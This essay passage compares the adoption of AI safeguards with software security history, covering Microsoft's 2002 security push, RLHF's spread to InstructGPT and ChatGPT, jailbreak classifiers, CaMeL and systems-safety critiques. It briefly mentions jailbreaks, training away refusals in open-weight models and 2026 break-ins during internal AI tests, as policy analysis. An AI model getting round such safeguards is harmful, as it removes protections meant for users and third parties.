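Sometimes a disaster changes a company's practices more than any rule does. In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's software and disrupted businesses around the world. Large customers complained, and in January 2002 Bill Gates told all employees to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft stopped most Windows development for about two months while thousands of engineers took security training and searched their code for flaws. After two more worms in 2003, Microsoft turned on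 the Windows firewall by default in 2004 and made a set of security checks compulsory for most of its products.

The overhaul's early results were good. By Microsoft's own count, Windows Server 2003 needed less than half as many serious security bulletins as Windows 2000 over a comparable period. But memory errors still accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixed each year from 2006 to 2018. This suggests that training and code review did not remove the underlying problem, the programming language, though the overhaul may still have reduced the total number of vulnerabilities.

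The change in priorities did not last either. In 2014 Microsoft broke up the group that had led the work. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials, and the following year the government's Cyber Safety Review Board called the company's security culture "inadequate". The board found that Microsoft had drifted from the approach Gates set out in 2002. Microsoft then promised again to put security first and tied part of its executives' pay to security.

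The firewall stayed in place after the enthusiasm faded, presumably because it was a default setting that took no further effort to keep. OpenAI and Anthropic are at an earlier stage. They tightened their internal testing after the break-ins of 2026, and the classifiers and monitoring they have built into their test systems seem more likely to last the next few years than a general promise to be careful.

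### The case against mandates

A law that names a technique can keep it in use after better ones appear. In 2003 the US standards agency NIST published advice that led many organisations to make people change their passwords regularly. People made small, predictable changes, and NIST reversed the advice in 2017. By then other rule-makers had copied the original advice, and for years afterwards the payment card industry still required new passwords every 90 days.

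AI safeguards change quickly. In early 2025, a regulator who wanted companies to use the best published defence against jailbreaks might have required separate classifiers for requests and answers. A year later, Anthropic had a system that cost about 29 times less to run and probably resisted attacks better. A company following the rule would have had to keep the older classifiers or run both systems.

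Laws that require only a documented process avoid this problem, but they can reward paperwork, since a company can write an excellent risk assessment for a model with weak filters. The White House made much the same complaint about its suppliers' signed statements, but published no evidence that the statements had made software less secure.

A standard that lists the attacks a system must resist leaves companies free to improve their methods, as long as someone keeps the list up to date. FAR.AI plans to revise its own list, but a legislature would probably be too slow to keep one current. A law could instead require developers to pass tests that an expert body updates. That body would have a lot of power, so its independence from the companies would be very important.

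Lawmakers can also ban plainly bad practices. Since 2024, Britain has prohibited makers of connected devices from selling them with a shared default password such as "admin". The rule is cheap to follow, easy to check and unlikely to become outdated. Few AI practices are as clearly wrong, but one candidate for a ban is testing a model's hacking ability with its usual safeguards turned off, on a system that can reach the internet.

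## How well the comparison with software holds

Software security shows that a good technique can go unused for decades. AI safeguards may spread faster or slower than software security techniques did, and some may not be worth adopting.

### Time lags in software

In 1985, Samuel Redwine and William Riddle traced 14 software technologies, including Unix and formal verification, from first idea towards wide use. *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1998) reports that this took 17 years on average, with a range of 11 to 23. Going from a developed technology to a widely available one took an average of 7.5 years.

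According to Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, Redwine and Riddle thought it difficult or impossible to predict from these figures how long another technology would take. But they did find that adoption was almost immediate when people already recognised an urgent need, and fairly quick when the new technology was a small addition to one they already used.

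### How training on human feedback spread

AI safety has one clear case of fast adoption, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce output that people prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues presented it partly as a safety technique in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A system that learns by maximising a score may find ways to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good scoring rule.

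They had people watch pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a program playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot. The people chose the better clip, and a second program learned to predict their choices. If it gives the clips total scores of r₁ and r₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

If one behaviour scores a point higher than another, it has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices. The program producing the behaviour then learns to maximise its predicted score. People had to judge less than 1% of its behaviour. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

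Language models came next, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to ones written by people, but not to a copy of the article's first three sentences. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used a larger set of comparisons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and their models' summaries of Reddit posts beat those of much larger models trained without such feedback.

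OpenAI then applied the method to its commercial model, GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the internet rather than to follow instructions. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might bring up relativity and the Big Bang, according to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT using about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the outputs of different versions. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's even when InstructGPT was more than 100 times smaller, and they preferred them 85% of the time when the two models were the same size.

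The extra training runs for the largest version used about 1.8% as much computing as training GPT-3 itself. But they made the model worse at some academic tasks, which researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data, and warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced in January that InstructGPT models had become the default for its business customers. It was the first time the company had used its alignment research in a product. ChatGPT followed in November, and OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had trained the chatbot with the same methods.

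### Whether this was really faster

The method took a little over five years to get from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT, less than half the 11 years of Redwine and Riddle's fastest software case. But Redwine and Riddle started counting much earlier in a technology's life. Christiano and colleagues write in the 2017 paper that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. Counting from 2012, the method took about ten years, only slightly less than the fastest software case.

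The end date is uncertain too. The InstructGPT models that customers received in January 2022 used the same feedback data but a slightly different training method, so the full method may not have reached the public until later that year.

Training on human feedback avoided most of the obstacles that keep safeguards from being deployed. It did not raise the cost of answering a question or require a redesign of the product. The researchers worked at the company that sold the model, so they could train on its customers' real prompts, which made a large difference. Raters preferred InstructGPT to a simpler baseline 73% of the time, but preferred models trained on two public collections of academic tasks to that baseline less than 30% of the time.

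Above all, it made the product better. The condition for adoption has no term for this. If G is the extra profit that a safeguard brings in, a firm should adopt it whenever

b × H + S + G > R + I + F + U

If G is large enough, the firm gains even if it bears none of the harm. Rust spread partly for the same reason, since it seemed to save Android's developers work. The adoption of human feedback therefore supports the lesson that techniques spread when they benefit the adopter overall, but it gives little reason to expect a safeguard that mainly protects third parties to spread as quickly.

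The early results also show that accuracy improved before refusal of harmful requests did. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text. But it usually followed harmful instructions, and when instructed to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues left training the model to refuse such instructions for later work.

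Within a year, ChatGPT did refuse some requests. By then OpenAI had the raters and the training process, so refusals were a small addition. It also had a reputation to protect. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* recalls that two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta had withdrawn its chatbot Galactica after complaints that it invented historical events. The article credits human feedback for the difference between the two launches, but ChatGPT's success is weak evidence for that. InstructGPT is a better test, because raters compared it with a model of the same design.

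### Where AI differs from software

A handful of companies control the leading AI models, which should make adoption faster because one company can change a default for millions of people, as WhatsApp did with encryption. Nobody can do that for the C language. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod point out that no single vendor controls C's specification or would be the only one to gain from improving it, so every company has a reason to let others pay for the work. Concentration can also hinder adoption, because when a leading AI company rejects a safeguard, all its customers go without it, and outsiders cannot add one that needs access to the model's internal states.

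Developers also replace their models within months, so they have no equivalent of the old C and C++ code that is so expensive to rewrite, and they can add safeguards with each new model. But they may have to rebuild safeguards that depend on a particular model, as OpenAI does with its activation classifiers. Old code also becomes safer as people fix its flaws, whereas a new model may have weaknesses that nobody has looked for yet. Rapid replacement favours safeguards that are easy to repeat for each model over those that need years of testing or proof.

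The comparison is weakest for static analysis and formal methods. Infer could point a programmer to a faulty line of code, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and nobody can find a mistake by reading them one at a time. Both methods still work on the ordinary software around a model, including the part of an agent that carries out its actions.

Attackers adapt in both fields, but this usually weakens AI safeguards more. Rust's compiler rejects most memory errors however skilled the attacker is. A classifier only makes jailbreaks harder to find, so it can prevent less harm as time passes after a company has paid for it. Companies therefore have a better reason to delay adopting classifiers than software makers had to delay adopting Rust. Designs such as CaMeL are closer to Rust because they enforce their limits in code.

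Open-weight models, which anyone can download, differ most from ordinary software. A software maker cannot force people to install a security update, but most want it because it protects them. Many AI safeguards restrict the user instead. Someone who wants help with an attack can keep an old version of the model or train away its refusals, and the developer will never see the requests. The developer therefore has to do most of the safety work before release and cannot correct a mistake in copies that people already have.

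Because of these differences, the software cases are a poor guide to how long adoption will take. They are more useful for explaining why it is delayed, since running costs, false alarms and weak incentives have also affected AI companies.

### When companies are right to say no

Many safety techniques may go unused because they do not work well enough. Researchers who knew how the defences worked have broken most of the ones they attacked. A company that decides not to use such a defence has made a good decision, so calling the result a gap between research and practice would be misleading.

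Software companies have also adopted techniques too early. Pfleeger describes organisations that bought CASE tools, which automate parts of software design, before the tools disappeared from the market. Others trained staff in methods that they never properly used. Britain's Ministry of Defence required formal methods for safety-critical systems when there was little evidence of how much they helped.

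Outsiders can't tell from a technique's lack of use whether it is weak or works well but is too expensive. Independent tests can help distinguish the two. CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in several such tests, so its limited use is more likely due to its high cost and the tasks it fails to complete than to poor security.

Another useful question is what would happen if the main obstacle disappeared. Google and OpenAI put activation probes into products when the probes made screening much cheaper, which suggests that cost had been a barrier. But certified robustness would do little against jailbreaks even if it were free.

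The developers of the weaker models on FAR.AI's leaderboard had left out published methods that worked for similar companies, so poor quality is probably not why those methods went unused.

A company's decision not to use a tool is also better evidence about the tool's quality if the company has tried it. Google gave up on FindBugs after three serious attempts to use it. But many of the data scientists whom Mink and colleagues interviewed did not know that the attacks existed, so their not using defences is almost no evidence about how good those defences were.

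These signs can conflict. Google's use of a text watermark suggests that incentives, rather than quality, kept OpenAI from using one, but such watermarks are easy to remove, which is a reasonable argument against using them.

### Good ideas that never spread

Most of the software histories end with at least partial adoption, because people seldom write the history of a technique that disappeared. This makes eventual success look more likely than it is, and can make ordinary features of a technique look like causes of its success.

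Redwine and Riddle's 17-year average may leave out the slowest cases. According to Locklear, only six of their 14 technologies had reached the final stage by 1985, so the average covers only those six unless Redwine and Riddle estimated completion dates for the other eight. Formal verification was one of the eight, and most potential users of formal methods were still not using them in 1994.

Testable specifications are one software idea that never became routine. For a cash machine, a programmer could write a short piece of code that checks whether the change in balance after a withdrawal is allowed. A computer could then test thousands of withdrawals automatically, and the programmer could later try to prove that every withdrawal passes the check. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod trace this combination of testing and proof to the 1970s and write that it "should have become routine practice long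 ago, but somehow has not".

The idea is easy to try, works in languages programmers already know and can be applied to one small part of a program at first. Redwine and Riddle's findings suggest that it should have spread quickly. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod blame a cultural split, in which some supporters of proof treated testing as a rival, and a market that rewards fast releases. Both advocate the idea, so they may underestimate how many programmers considered it and decided it was not worth the effort. In either case, being easy to try and to adopt gradually was not enough to make the idea spread quickly.

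### The systems-safety objection

A company that adopts every good safety technique may still be unsafe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes this case using research on disasters. (AUC is a common score for how well a classifier performs.) The paper argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including its managers, deadlines and incentives, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed.

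Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, several engineers warned that launching in cold weather was dangerous, but pressure at NASA and its contractor led managers to approve the launch anyway. Safeguards can also cause harm. In 2024, a badly formatted update to a popular security program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and finance.

AI has similar cases. The chain of agents leaked job applicants' details because of how the agents passed messages to each other, even though each agent was running CaMeL, without policies. The break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal tests also fit the argument, since they resulted from decisions about when to use safeguards.

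Kroll and colleagues recommend giving critics real influence over decisions, investigating failures without assigning blame, and paying attention to small irregularities before they become serious. They warn that a company cannot install a safety culture the way it installs software. If nobody has to listen to an official critic, appointing one may only make a project look well scrutinised.

But the break-ins also support the case for technical safeguards. If the companies are right that their usual protections would have prevented the incidents, better management would have helped mainly by keeping those protections switched on. Kroll and colleagues themselves call component-level properties such as robustness "necessary for responsible design", but say they are not enough to establish safety.

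Their evidence also has a selection problem, because it comes mostly from disasters. Many organisations rush their work or discourage bad news without causing a catastrophe, so accidents alone cannot show how much those habits raise the risk. The accidents do show that a list of adopted techniques is a poor measure of safety unless it also records which systems each technique covers, including internal ones, and who is allowed to turn it off.
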